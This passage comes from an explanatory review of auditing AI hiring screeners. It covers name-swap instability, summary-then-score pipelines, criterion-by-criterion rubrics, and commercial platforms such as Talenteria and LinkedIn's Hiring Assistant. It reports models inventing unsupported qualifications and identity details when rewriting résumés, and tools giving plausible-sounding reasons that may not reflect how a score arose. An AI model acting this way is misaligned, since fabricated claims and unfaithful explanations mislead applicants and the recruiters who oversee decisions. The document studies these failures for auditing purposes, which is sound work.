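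When GPT-4o-mini judged fit directly from the résumé, average scores ranged from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. That gap is very small, and the names account for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, but it consistently favoured the same groups. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 0.04 points when the judge saw only the evaluative sentence, and 0.02 when it saw the whole summary. Five of six statistical tests still detected a faint group difference in the sentences that Gemma wrote, but none of the six did in those that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

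So judging from the evaluative sentence nearly eliminated the consistent racial difference but made individual scores less stable. An audit that compares groups would show only the improvement. Suppose Amira Haddad scores 7 under her own name and 5 as Anna Hughes, while another applicant scores 5 under the first name and 7 under the second. The two names have the same average and the same pass rate, yet changing the name changed both outcomes. An auditor would have to compare scores for the same résumé under different names to detect this.

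Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. They argue that it is harmful even though it doesn't disadvantage any group, because an applicant's chances shouldn't depend on something arbitrary. The instability also undermines the reasons for a score. If Haddad got a 5 for "limited leadership experience" because her summary said she "supported" a team, where another version would have said "led", then the summarising call introduced that reason.

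### The summary as a cause of the score

The choice of summary changed scores much more than the choice of name did. GPT-4o-mini gave an average fit of 5.6 when it judged the résumés directly, 7.0 when it judged Gemma's summaries, and 7.8 when it judged its own summaries. An employer with a cut-off of 7 could pass many more applicants by changing the model that writes the summaries. Some of the difference between the two summary scores may come from models' tendency to favour their own writing.

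The instructions for the fourth sentence probably contributed to the higher scores. That sentence must describe how the applicant's experience "aligns" with the job, which leaves no obvious way to say that it doesn't. Such an instruction biases the summary in the applicant's favour before scoring begins, and an auditor can see this only if the record includes the prompt.

These different averages also make the flip rates harder to compare, because a fixed cut-off of 6 will produce more flips when scores cluster around 6 than when they are mostly higher. But the score ranges, which don't depend on a cut-off, were also widest for the evaluative sentence.

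The best evidence that framing affects scores even when the facts are present comes from the 446 cases in which the agency of Gemma's fourth sentence varied most with the name. When GPT-4o-mini judged the whole summary, scores differed by two points or more in 15.2% of these cases, compared with 5.1% of the others. These applicants were no harder to judge, since their scores from the résumé had an average range of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, the difference between the two groups was much smaller (7.8% and 6.1%).

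The more two sentences differed in agency, the more their scores tended to differ. But agency and how subjective the wording was together explained only 9% of the variation in score differences for one judge and 17% for the other. An employer that monitored its summaries for these two qualities would miss most of what affects the scores.

All four models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the size of the effects may be very different today. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias by race or ethnicity in the four models they audited, so a newer judge might have no consistent racial difference to remove. The résumés are also unusually uniform. Every applicant has a bachelor's degree and describes each job in four official phrases, whereas real applicants differ in style in ways that a summariser could pick up. No recruiter read any of the summaries, and a person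 might be more or less sensitive to their wording than a model.

### Running the same name again

When swapping names produced a large shift in the wording of the fourth sentence, running the same name twice had also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. If the two kinds of shift were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. The researchers did not calculate this overlap for scores.

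Based on this, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each résumé a second time, unchanged, and sending it to a person if the two evaluations are very different. The employer doesn't need to know or guess anyone's race to do this.

The check is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a case counts as unstable on re-running if any of the eight names produced a large shift between its two runs, which takes sixteen calls. An employer who runs one name twice will, by definition, see a large shift only 5% of the time, while 22% to 29% of cases were unstable across names. A single re-run can therefore detect less than a quarter of those unstable cases. More repeats would detect more, but the study doesn't show how many an employer would need.

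Interpreting a name swap still requires re-running the pipeline with the same name. The hiring simulation's results don't include how much scores vary when the name stays the same, and some of the instability, possibly most of it, is ordinary variation. Swapping names changed the agency of GPT-4o-mini's sentences hardly more than re-running did, yet scores based on those sentences had an average range of 0.80, wider than the 0.74 for scores based on Gemma's.

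The same pattern appears when models judge other things. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that re-running a model that judges chatbot answers, with nothing changed, moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the check is still needed when the randomness setting is zero, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model can also change the output. Nghiem and colleagues had set the setting to zero, and GPT-4o-mini's agency score still changed in 72% of re-runs.

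A pipeline has a real advantage over a single call here, because a reviewer can repeat one step while holding the others fixed. Suppose she generates five summaries of Haddad's résumé and has the judge score each of them ten times. The variation in the scores then divides into two parts:

total variance = average variance among scores for the same summary + variance between the summaries' average scores

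If the five summaries receive average scores of 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the variance between them is 0.8. If repeated scores for the same summary have a variance of 0.2, the total variance is 1.0, and 80% of it comes from how the summarising call worded each summary. The reviewer would then know to fix the summaries before changing the scoring. With a single call, she could measure only the total variance.

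### Keeping facts apart from evaluation

Nghiem and colleagues recommend extracting the facts in one step, writing the evaluation in another, and monitoring each separately. They didn't test this design. The obvious test would have been to show the judge only the three factual sentences, which might have given scores as stable as the whole summary did.

There is still a good case for the separation, because the two kinds of text need different checks. A reviewer can compare "led a team of three for eight months" with the résumé, but that wouldn't settle whether Haddad's experience "aligns well" with a job. To check an evaluative sentence, the reviewer has to test whether it affected the score by saving it, changing it and scoring again. A tool that shows recruiters the evaluative summary as an explanation, when the judge has already used it as evidence, encourages them to skip this test.

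Checking the facts is hard. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, studied a pipeline that rewrites a résumé to suit a job and then uses the new version to write interview questions. Of 60 rewritten résumés, 58 contained at least one claim that the original didn't support, and the average was 6.8. The pipeline would use these claims as facts in its later steps. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, added unsupported claims to 18 of 20 résumés.

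Rewriting a résumé to impress an employer encourages embellishment. Extracted facts should contain much less of it, as the factual sentences in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment did. Their prompt also repeatedly told the models not to invent anything. A similar instruction in Takano's pipeline reduced the average number of unsupported claims to 0.92, although half the résumés still had at least one.

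Some of the errors would matter in any extraction step. The model sometimes dropped qualifiers such as "basic", which would turn basic SQL into SQL. In one set of runs, 47% of the rewritten résumés credited the applicant with meeting a requirement that Takano had planted in the job advertisement and that the original résumé didn't meet. The simplest protection against this is to keep the advertisement out of the extraction call, just as leaving out a name prevents it from influencing a call. But removing names can cause other errors. The original résumés were anonymous, and in 6 of the 60 outputs the model made up identity details.

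Even after Takano checked another 60 rewritten résumés against a complete list of each applicant's real qualifications, 45 still contained an unsupported claim. The review corrected every invented identity but only a little over half of the dropped qualifiers and newly invented claims. A recruiter would have less time and no such list. Linking each extracted claim to its source passage, as Zhao and Wei recommend, would make the missing word "basic" much easier to spot.

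Both studies suggest that the risk is greatest for people with varied careers. In Nghiem and colleagues' data, résumés with more jobs tended to undergo large shifts in framing more often. In Takano's study, the model blended an applicant's specialities more often when the specialities were less similar, though only four of the ten résumés had more than one.

### No direct comparison of the reasons

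No published study appears to run the same hiring task as both a single call and a pipeline and then test the reasons each gives. Lo and colleagues compared how closely the two agreed with recruiters, and Filatova and colleagues compared their pipeline only with recruiters. Outside hiring, *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) compares single models with pipelines on general reasoning, logic and programming problems.

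The closest hiring study is *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each screened 600 invented applications with and without a two-agent setup. In that setup, one agent sees only the résumé and the other sees only the job posting, so all the evidence has to pass through their messages. This raised the share of applications that passed from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus 4.7.

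The two procedures also chose different people. The researchers lowered the one-call cut-off until both procedures passed about the same number of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three single-call runs and 36 passed all three two-agent runs, but only 24 were in both groups. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because two runs of the same procedure always agreed with each other more than with a run of the other procedure.

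Splitting the work can therefore produce a different decision from the one a single call would have made, and the pipeline's record explains only the pipeline's decision. An employer can't use a single-call screener for speed and then run a pipeline to find out why the screener rejected someone.

Some of the choices that only the two-agent procedure made were also inconsistent. In three new runs with GPT-5.5, all 24 of the applications that both procedures had chosen passed every time, but only 7 of the 12 that only the two agents had chosen did. Of the 19 that only the single call had chosen, 17 passed again. The researchers warn that these were selected cases and don't show that two-agent screening is less reliable in general. Overall, the two procedures repeated their choices about equally often. They differed in their decision rules and number of calls as well as in the division of roles,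 so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

A direct test would give both designs the same model, résumés and criteria, and run the same counterfactual tests on the reasons from each. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the pipeline's reasons. If Haddad lost points because her summary had "supported" instead of "led", that reason might not appear in the justification the recruiter reads. The saved summary would contain the word, but nothing there would show that it lowered her score.

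## An audit of criterion-by-criterion scoring

An employer can have a model mark each criterion in a rubric as present or absent and quote the résumé line that supports each mark. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then calculates the total from the marks by a fixed rule. Because nothing else goes into the total, the marks are the reason for it, however the model arrived at them. This design is the strongest argument for splitting the work.

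### Marks that determine the total

Suppose an employer sets points for four requirements of the project manager's job, and the tool keeps this record for Amira Haddad.

| Criterion | Points | Mark | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years in logistics | 3 | Present | "Logistics analyst, 2019 to 2022"; "Logistics coordinator, 2022 to 2025" |
| One year leading a team | 4 | Absent | None |
| Project management certificate | 2 | Present | "Certificate in project management" |
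| Experience with SQL | 1 | Present | "wrote SQL reports on late deliveries" |

Let m be 1 for a criterion marked present and 0 for one marked absent, and let w be its points. The program computes:

total = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄ = 3 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 6

Haddad lost exactly four points for the missing year of leadership. A reviewer can learn this without running the tool again, and it stays true even if the model is biased. If the total changes when a reviewer renames her Anna Hughes, at least one mark must have changed, and comparing the two records will show which. In the three-call pipeline that scored her earlier, the name could change the score without leaving any trace.

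Lo and colleagues also add up scores to get a total, but a model sets their five category scores without giving reasons. A mark on a single criterion is narrow enough to be right or wrong, so the auditor's task becomes checking whether the marks are right.

Quotations make only some of the marks easier to check. A program can confirm that a quoted line appears word for word in the résumé, which rules out invented evidence, and a person can then judge whether the line meets the criterion. But an "absent" mark has no line to quote, so anyone who doubts it has to read the whole résumé.

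### Résumés with known qualifications

To find out how often a model's marks are right, one needs résumés whose qualifications are known in advance. Roy and colleagues made some for the audit they published in November 2026. They took 14 jobs in India, in information technology, law, healthcare management, medicine and education, and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each that met only the required qualifications. For each job they chose three required qualifications and three preferred ones. They then removed the evidence for one, two or all three of the required ones, or added evidence for one, two or all three of the preferred ones. Three qualifications allow seven such selections, so with the original résumé:

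(1 + 7 + 7) × 14 = 210 résumés

Four open models assessed each résumé 20 times, which makes 16,800 evaluations.

One job, for a backend software engineer, requires experience with SQL, automated testing and REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data). To remove SQL, the researchers deleted the words in the résumé that showed the applicant had used it. They therefore knew the right mark without asking a recruiter.

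Experts in several of the fields also compared original and edited résumés, with the edits highlighted. Of their 186 judgements, 79.6% agreed with the intended effect of the edit. The disagreement matters more for overall scores than for marks on individual criteria, because people can differ over how much a missing line weakens a candidate but rarely over whether the line is there.

### Six ways to ask for a judgement

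Roy and colleagues asked for judgements in six forms.

| Form | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject |
| Grade | Suitability from 1 to 5 |
| Score | Suitability from 0 to 100 |
| Rubric | Present, absent or unclear for each qualification |
| Pair | The stronger of two résumés, or a tie |
| List | A ranking of four résumés |

The models received each pair of résumés in both orders and each list of four in all 24. All four models picked the stronger résumé of a pair more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. A candidate who lost because of her résumé's position in the prompt could not learn that from an account of her strengths and weaknesses.

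The next table covers three of the forms that judge one résumé at a time. It shows how many of the 14 jobs had a worse average judgement after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

This measure makes the 0-to-100 score look better than it is, because it counts any fall in the average, however small. Still, chance alone would lower the average in only about half of the 14 jobs, far fewer than the 13 or 14 where it fell.

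The yes-or-no answers hid large differences in score. For the backend engineer's job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without the three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added. The model answered "shortlist" every time for every version, so a recruiter who saw only these answers could not have told a candidate who met the requirements from one who lacked three of them.

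A different problem with scores is that their meaning depends on the model. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best separated each model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. So a score of 60 would usually go with "shortlist" from MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra but with "reject" from the other two. A rule such as "reject anyone who lacks a required qualification" means the same thing with every model, as long as the marks are right.

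### Missing qualifications that the rubric missed

The rubric reliably detected qualifications that Roy and colleagues had added, but it was much worse at detecting when they had removed required ones. When they removed three, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A fixed scoring rule turns such errors directly into points. Suppose each of the three requirements is worth one point and the model marks a requirement as present whenever it misses its removal. A candidate who meets none of the requirements would get an average of 3 × 0.74 = 2.2 points from MiniMax-M3 and 3 × 0.13 = 0.4 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An auditor who checked only the addition would find no error in either total.

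One possible cause is that a model infers the qualification from the rest of the résumé. Someone who has spent three years building backend services has probably used SQL, even if her résumé doesn't mention it. Lo and colleagues wanted their extractor to make such inferences. An employer may want them too, but the rubric should then specify whether "present" means stated or merely likely.

A quotation can expose a false "present". If a résumé had no line about SQL, a model required to quote one would have to leave the quotation blank, invent a line that a program could reject, or offer a weaker line that a recruiter could reject if she read it. A false "absent" is harder to catch. The models' success with added qualifications suggests that they seldom made that mistake here, but models often made it in Rastogi's quiz experiments.

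Roy and colleagues also compared decisions with the reasons given for them. They found new problems in the justification in all 93 cases where an outside instruction had reversed the decision, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where it had not. They note that these checks measure consistency, not the model's internal reasoning. That limitation matters less when a program computes the decision from the marks, because explaining the total doesn't require the model's reasoning, though the model's reasons for each mark remain as uncertain as before.

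### Weights that nobody declared

A model that returns a single score has to weigh the qualifications against each other, often with little guidance. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) include an example prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They work at Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and used the prompt to compare general-purpose models with the company's own. It lists six criteria, including skills, seniority and education, and asks for one final score. Identical core responsibilities should get "extra weight" and recent experience should count "more heavily", but the prompt doesn't specify numerical weights.

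Roy and colleagues tested whether the three required qualifications for each job had equal effects on the score. The effects differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of 14 jobs and four models. The preferred qualifications had unequal effects in 27. For yes-or-no decisions, the counts were only 15 for required qualifications and 1 for preferred ones, but this doesn't show that the decisions were even-handed, because qualifications that never change the decision all have the same effect of zero.

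For the backend engineer's job, the estimated change in score when one required qualification disappears is as follows.

| Model | SQL removed | Automated testing removed | REST APIs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | −7.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.87 | +1.96 | −5.47 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −3.85 | +0.68 | −3.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −19.55 | −3.68 | −10.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B deducted more than five times as many points for missing SQL as for missing automated testing. Two models gave slightly higher scores without the evidence of testing, but these estimates have no margins of error and the true effects may be zero. Telling an applicant that she lacked "SQL and automated testing" would describe her résumé accurately but mislead her about how each gap affected her score.

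Unequal weights can be sensible, and some of the differences may reflect how much text each edit removed. But the employer never chose these weights and no record contains them, which is a problem for an auditor.

The three effects for MiniMax-M3 add up to −11.2, not far from the actual fall of 12.5 points. When effects add up this well, a list of weights is a fair summary of how the model scores. Hoffmann and colleagues recovered such a list, which they call the model's implicit weights, from the scores that Gemini gave their 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers and projects. They looked for the weights that best reproduce those scores in the equation

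score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where a is the score of a reference candidate who suits the project well. Each x is 1 if a profile departs from the reference in a particular way and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the weight of that departure. On real profiles, experience and daily rates tend to rise together, so nobody could tell which of them a model was rewarding. In the invented set they vary independently, and each b is the average change in score that the attribute causes.

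Besides the penalties for inexperience and a blank reputation, Gemini 2.0 Flash took off 0.7 points for skills far from those the client wanted and 0.3 for skills close to them. It took off 0.5 for wanting to work remotely on an on-site project and less than 0.1 for preferring part-time work.

An employer can compare such penalties with the weights it has declared. If it had said that skills and experience should count equally, these scores would seem to conflict with that, because too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, about three times as much as badly mismatched skills did. But the comparison depends on the values tested, which here were one year of experience instead of five, and Angular instead of Node.js (both are tools for building websites). A declared weight is therefore easier to check if it refers to a specific difference between candidates rather than just to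 "experience".

Gemini also lowered the score when a freelancer's daily rate was below the client's budget. One justification was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". This was informative because the stated reason matched a measured effect. But the profile already gave the freelancer's years of experience, so an inexperienced freelancer with a low rate would lose points twice. A client who wanted the cheaper of two equal candidates would get the more expensive one.

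The weights describe the model's general policy better than they explain one person's score. They accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a score predicted from the weights for a single pairing is typically off by about 1.3 × √0.10 = 0.4 points. The weights also varied a little with the name on the profile. For men with Arabic names, missing experience lowered the score by about 0.07 points less, and a blank reputation lowered it by about 0.07 points more. When Gemini ranked profiles side by side instead of scoring them, it relied more on skills and on social and demographic characteristics, so weights recovered from one form of judgement may not hold for another. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only this model, which is now old.

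A fixed rule applies the same declared weights to everyone, so any difference in how it treats two groups must come from the criteria the employer chose or from the marks.

### One criterion per call or the whole rubric at once

A rubric of ten criteria can go to the model in one call or in ten. In a single call, the mark on one criterion can affect the mark on another.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured one form of this spill-over in the marking of student essays: the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every separate grade. He calculated the correlation between a model's grades for five writing skills after adjusting for the quality of the essay and the severity of the model. When six inexpensive models graded each skill in a separate call, the correlation fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli had not planned this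 test in advance, and he found no good evidence that the effect is stronger in models than in trained human markers. The same effect could influence Lo and colleagues' five category scores.

Marks can also change with the rest of the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* is the short description of a remedy, but the paper's measurements are more useful here. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares marks from separate calls with marks from a single call, on chatbot replies to medical questions. With Qwen3-32B, 88.7% of individual marks stayed the same, but only 36% of replies kept every mark. The two figures fit together, because a small chance of change on each mark adds up over a long list. If each of nine marks had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all nine would do so 34% of the time:

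0.887⁹ = 0.34

Chance variation between runs explains little of this, since repeated runs agreed on at least 98% of marks. On a set of scientific questions, reordering the criteria changed at least one of Qwen3-14B's marks for 74% of answers. Adding irrelevant criteria had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B.

Separate calls rule out this kind of spill-over. If the call about SQL contains only the résumé and the SQL criterion, the mark can't depend on the rest of the rubric. An employer can add a criterion without affecting the other marks, and a reviewer who doubts one mark can repeat just that call. Other parts of the résumé can still affect the mark, including the name if the employer leaves it in.

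It is less clear that separate calls make the marks more accurate. The best evidence that they do comes from *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which models judged whether a chatbot's reply met each requirement in its instructions. *RubricEval* reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on requirements the reply met and the accuracy on those it didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

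| Model | Whole list in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 82.2% |

The way Pan and colleagues built the test probably exaggerates these large gains. They had four models judge whole lists of criteria in one call and kept only those on which the models disagreed, which are the cases whole-list judging handles badly. They then derived the correct answers from judgements of one criterion at a time. Human readers agreed with 85% of the answers they checked.

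Another of their results is easier to trust, because this selection doesn't obviously favour it. Asking for a rationale before each verdict added 7 to 8 points when the models judged one criterion per call. A hiring tool should therefore probably ask for the quotation before the mark.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and human marks. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 5,003 judgements with each method, on material including chemistry answers, essays and conversations. Neither method was clearly better overall. Luna and Gemini were about 1.5 points more accurate with the whole rubric, but that advantage disappeared when one set of essays by language learners was excluded.

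Although the two methods were equally accurate, they disagreed on 12% to 24% of marks, depending on the model. By comparison, repeating the whole-rubric call changed 7% to 14% of marks. The runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could explain some of the difference. An employer that switched methods might keep the same average accuracy but reverse the result for some applicants.

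Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Much of the cost comes from the text the model writes for each criterion, which it has to write either way. The extra cost seems modest for a hiring tool, because it lets a reviewer test the mark for each criterion separately.

### Checking the marks

The models made many mistakes even when they scored one criterion at a time. On the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models matched the human mark in 70% to 80% of cases. A résumé criterion such as "has a project management certificate" may be easier to score because it leaves less room for judgement than many of the criteria in those sets, but "communicates well" leaves more.

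Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 marks for research reports, and least often on the least important criteria. For graded criteria, Sunkavalli found that 12 models' average scores for the same essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. If an applicant's leadership rating fell after such an update, even a complete record of both ratings would not show that the model had become stricter.

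Running the same model several times doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that repetition made scores more stable but no more accurate. Adding a second model as a checker also helps less than expected, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human marks on all seven sets with graded criteria. Clarifying the criteria may only increase agreement among the models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubrics brought five judge models closer to one another but no closer to people.

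An employer can get better evidence by editing résumés, as Roy and colleagues did. If the employer deletes the line about Haddad's certificate, the correct mark for that criterion becomes "absent", and the employer can count how often the model's mark changes to match. If it changes only a quarter of the time, the criterion needs rewording or a different model before the employer uses it to score anyone.

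## What commercial tools show recruiters, and whether people notice wrong advice

Most employers buy their screening software, so a recruiter checking a score can see only what the vendor displays. Privacy International, a London charity, tried two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Its July report, *Humanless Resources?*, describes what an employer saw on them. Both platforms give each applicant a match score and a short written assessment.

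### The same résumé ten times

Privacy International signed up as an employer for free trials and posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (*Technical Annex*, 2026). One staff member applied to every legal advertisement with the same plain résumé, and another did the same for the technologist jobs. They also sent ten applications to a single advertisement, and repeated the first round with résumés that ChatGPT had written.

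On Talenteria, the legal officer's résumé scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was steadier and gave the technologist 28% in eight cases out of ten. A recruiter normally receives each application once, so she could not know that another run might have changed the score by more than a point.

Differences of this size matter once an employer sets a cut-off. The charity set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, then applied again. Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below 6, but Talenteria left both unsorted, along with one that scored 7. All ten technologist applications scored below 6, but only two went into the rejected folder, while others with the same score of 2.83 did not. A recruiter could catch this mistake because the dashboard shows both the score and the folder.

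The ChatGPT résumés did better on both platforms, despite gaps that a human applicant would be unlikely to leave. Under "Education", the technologist's version had only the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Talenteria still gave it 4.57 every time but one, well above the plain résumé's best score of 3.3. Manatal's scores for identical copies of it ranged from 55% to 78%.

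This doesn't prove that the platforms prefer AI-written text, because ChatGPT was given the whole advertisement and told to build the résumé from it, while the staff had deliberately kept their own résumés bare. Privacy International suggests keyword matching may be the cause. Whatever the cause, an applicant could gain more by echoing the advertisement than she lost by leaving out her degree.

### From a written assessment to a number

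Both platforms gave some explanation for their scores. In one Manatal summary, the technologist met two required criteria but lacked experience in areas such as system administration and project management, and scored 23%. In a Talenteria summary, the legal officer had less than three years of relevant experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score", and scored 7 out of 10.

A recruiter can check the three years against the résumé, but she can't work out how they led to a 7, because neither platform disclosed how it weighted anything. An identical résumé got a 5.5 on another occasion, and the same sentence would have seemed just as suitable beside that score. The summaries were also worded differently for identical candidates, so two people with the same history could receive different reasons. The charity didn't test whether the reasons were true, for example by adding five years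 of legal work to the résumé.

It did change the job criteria on Manatal. When it added a requirement for proficiency in at least one of the United Nations' six official languages, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the résumés listed no languages. The six include English, which a model might reasonably infer from a résumé written in English. But Manatal didn't explain the increase, so a recruiter would have to guess the reason.

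Talenteria gave its most useful explanation for one of its worst decisions. Employers can set "knockout" questions that disqualify an applicant who answers badly. The charity asked which programming languages the technologist knew and gave "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The applicant named Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and got one star out of four. The explanation was that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages not on the list. A technical recruiter could see at once that knowing extra languages is no reason to mark someone down. The explanation was specific enough to dispute, whether or not it reflected how the tool reached the score.

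Talenteria also offers video interviews with a synthetic interviewer, which leave the longest record of anything the charity tested. The employer gets a recording, a transcript, a score for each question and a summary. Staff read the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, yet the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The sessions differed slightly because the interviewer generated its own follow-up questions and sometimes asked the same question twice. A recruiter could use the full transcript to confirm what the applicant had said, but not to learn why it scored 4.9.

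Manatal did not reply to the findings. Talenteria said it had since moved from a GPT-4 model to GPT-5, changed its scoring logic and begun letting recruiters override the match score, which they could not do during the trial. It also said that employers should not base a decision solely on the product, and that knockout questions are for strict requirements such as a licence or the right to work. The charity had found no such guidance on the page where it set up the questions.

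Talenteria also said that it releases a new version about once a month. A reviewer who investigates a rejection months later may therefore be unable to rerun the system that produced it. If the record omits the model version, she can't tell from it whether the system has changed.

The trials used free accounts and covered two people's résumés and two jobs, so they can't establish how often such errors happen to paying customers. But they are good evidence that a tool can give a reasonable-looking explanation for a score that is partly due to chance.

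### A deployed system built in steps

In LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, a much larger product, a supervising agent plans the work and passes it to specialised agents. LinkedIn's engineers described this design in October 2025, and ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) summarises their account.

| Agent | What it does | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|
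| Intake | Turns a description of the job into a list of qualifications | Reviews the list before any evaluation |
| Sourcing | Writes and refines searches of LinkedIn profiles | Receives the candidates it finds |
| Evaluation | Judges candidates against the qualifications | Sees a recommendation with reasons and evidence |
| Outreach | Messages candidates and answers their questions | Supplies answers to common questions |
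| Screening | Prepares questions, transcribes and summarises conversations | Can take over at any time |
| Learning | Infers preferences from the recruiter's actions | Approves changes to the qualifications |

Another agent stores the information the system keeps about each recruiter. LinkedIn's engineers separated planning from execution because they found that models followed instructions unreliably and sometimes made things up. Smaller, well-defined tasks reduced these errors. The engineers' main reason was reliability, whereas Lo and colleagues put more weight on explainability.

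The written list of qualifications is the most useful feature for an auditor. A recruiter can remove a bad criterion before it affects anyone, and the system can't change the list later without her approval. In Yuksel and colleagues' system, by contrast, the rubric changed from round to round.

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant shows recruiters evidence that comes at least partly from the candidate's profile. HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025) reports that the agent names the skills and competencies behind each recommendation. LinkedIn's head of engineering for the product told Computer Weekly that it gives "explanations and evidence" for its top candidates. But the evaluation agent also uses "historical engagement data", meaning records of past activity. If those records moved a candidate up the list and the explanation named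 only her skills, the explanation would be incomplete.

According to LinkedIn figures reported in ZenML's *Building an AI Hiring Assistant with Agentic LLMs* (2025), users of the company's hiring assistant spent 48% less time reviewing applications and reviewed 62% fewer profiles. LinkedIn also has benchmarks for the evaluation agent and uses language models to judge whether outputs are coherent and factually accurate. ZenML's summary of the engineers' account includes no accuracy figures and no test of whether the evidence shown to recruiters produced the recommendation.

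It does explain what LinkedIn treats as success. If a recruiter engages with a recommended candidate, the system counts this as a strong positive signal and learns to recommend similar candidates. That works if recruiters judge candidates for themselves. If they tend to accept whatever the tool recommends, their clicks will reinforce its recommendations, good or bad. Reviewing 62% fewer profiles saves time, but any wrongly rejected applicant would be among the profiles nobody looks at.

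### Records that recruiters rarely open

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals about how they use generative AI. Almost all said they made the decisions themselves, but many also described relying on the tools' output without checking it. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and that she was still in control because the agent did only what she told it. Another said she didn't necessarily have to double-check her filtering tool's choices.

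One recruiter kept full transcripts of his interviews and attached AI summaries of them to candidates' files for the hiring manager. He said it was "very uncommon that someone will actually go and review" the transcripts. The summaries could be checked against the transcripts, but this had little effect because people usually read only the summaries.

The same recruiters distrust the kind of résumé that Manatal and Talenteria rewarded. Several said they suspect AI wrote an application when it matches the advertisement too perfectly, and one called bold type in the text a "yellow flag". Together, a tool that favours such résumés and a recruiter who distrusts them could reject many applicants, whether or not their résumés echo the advertisement.

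These accounts come from 22 people, most of whom had answered a LinkedIn message, so they can't show how common any habit is. But all 22 hire people for a living, which is unusual among participants in this research.

*Key findings* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describe a tension between making recruitment efficient and keeping people meaningfully involved in every decision. The tension was most noticeable when employers were rejecting applicants.

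### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a recommendation changes a decision, which interviews can't show. The study had 528 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies people for research. Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, as their names and student societies made clear. These four were equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

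Everyone did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations that they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations in advance. Some were even-handed, some always favoured one group, and some favoured it about as strongly as real models had in the researchers' tests.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured the White candidates and how often participants chose both.

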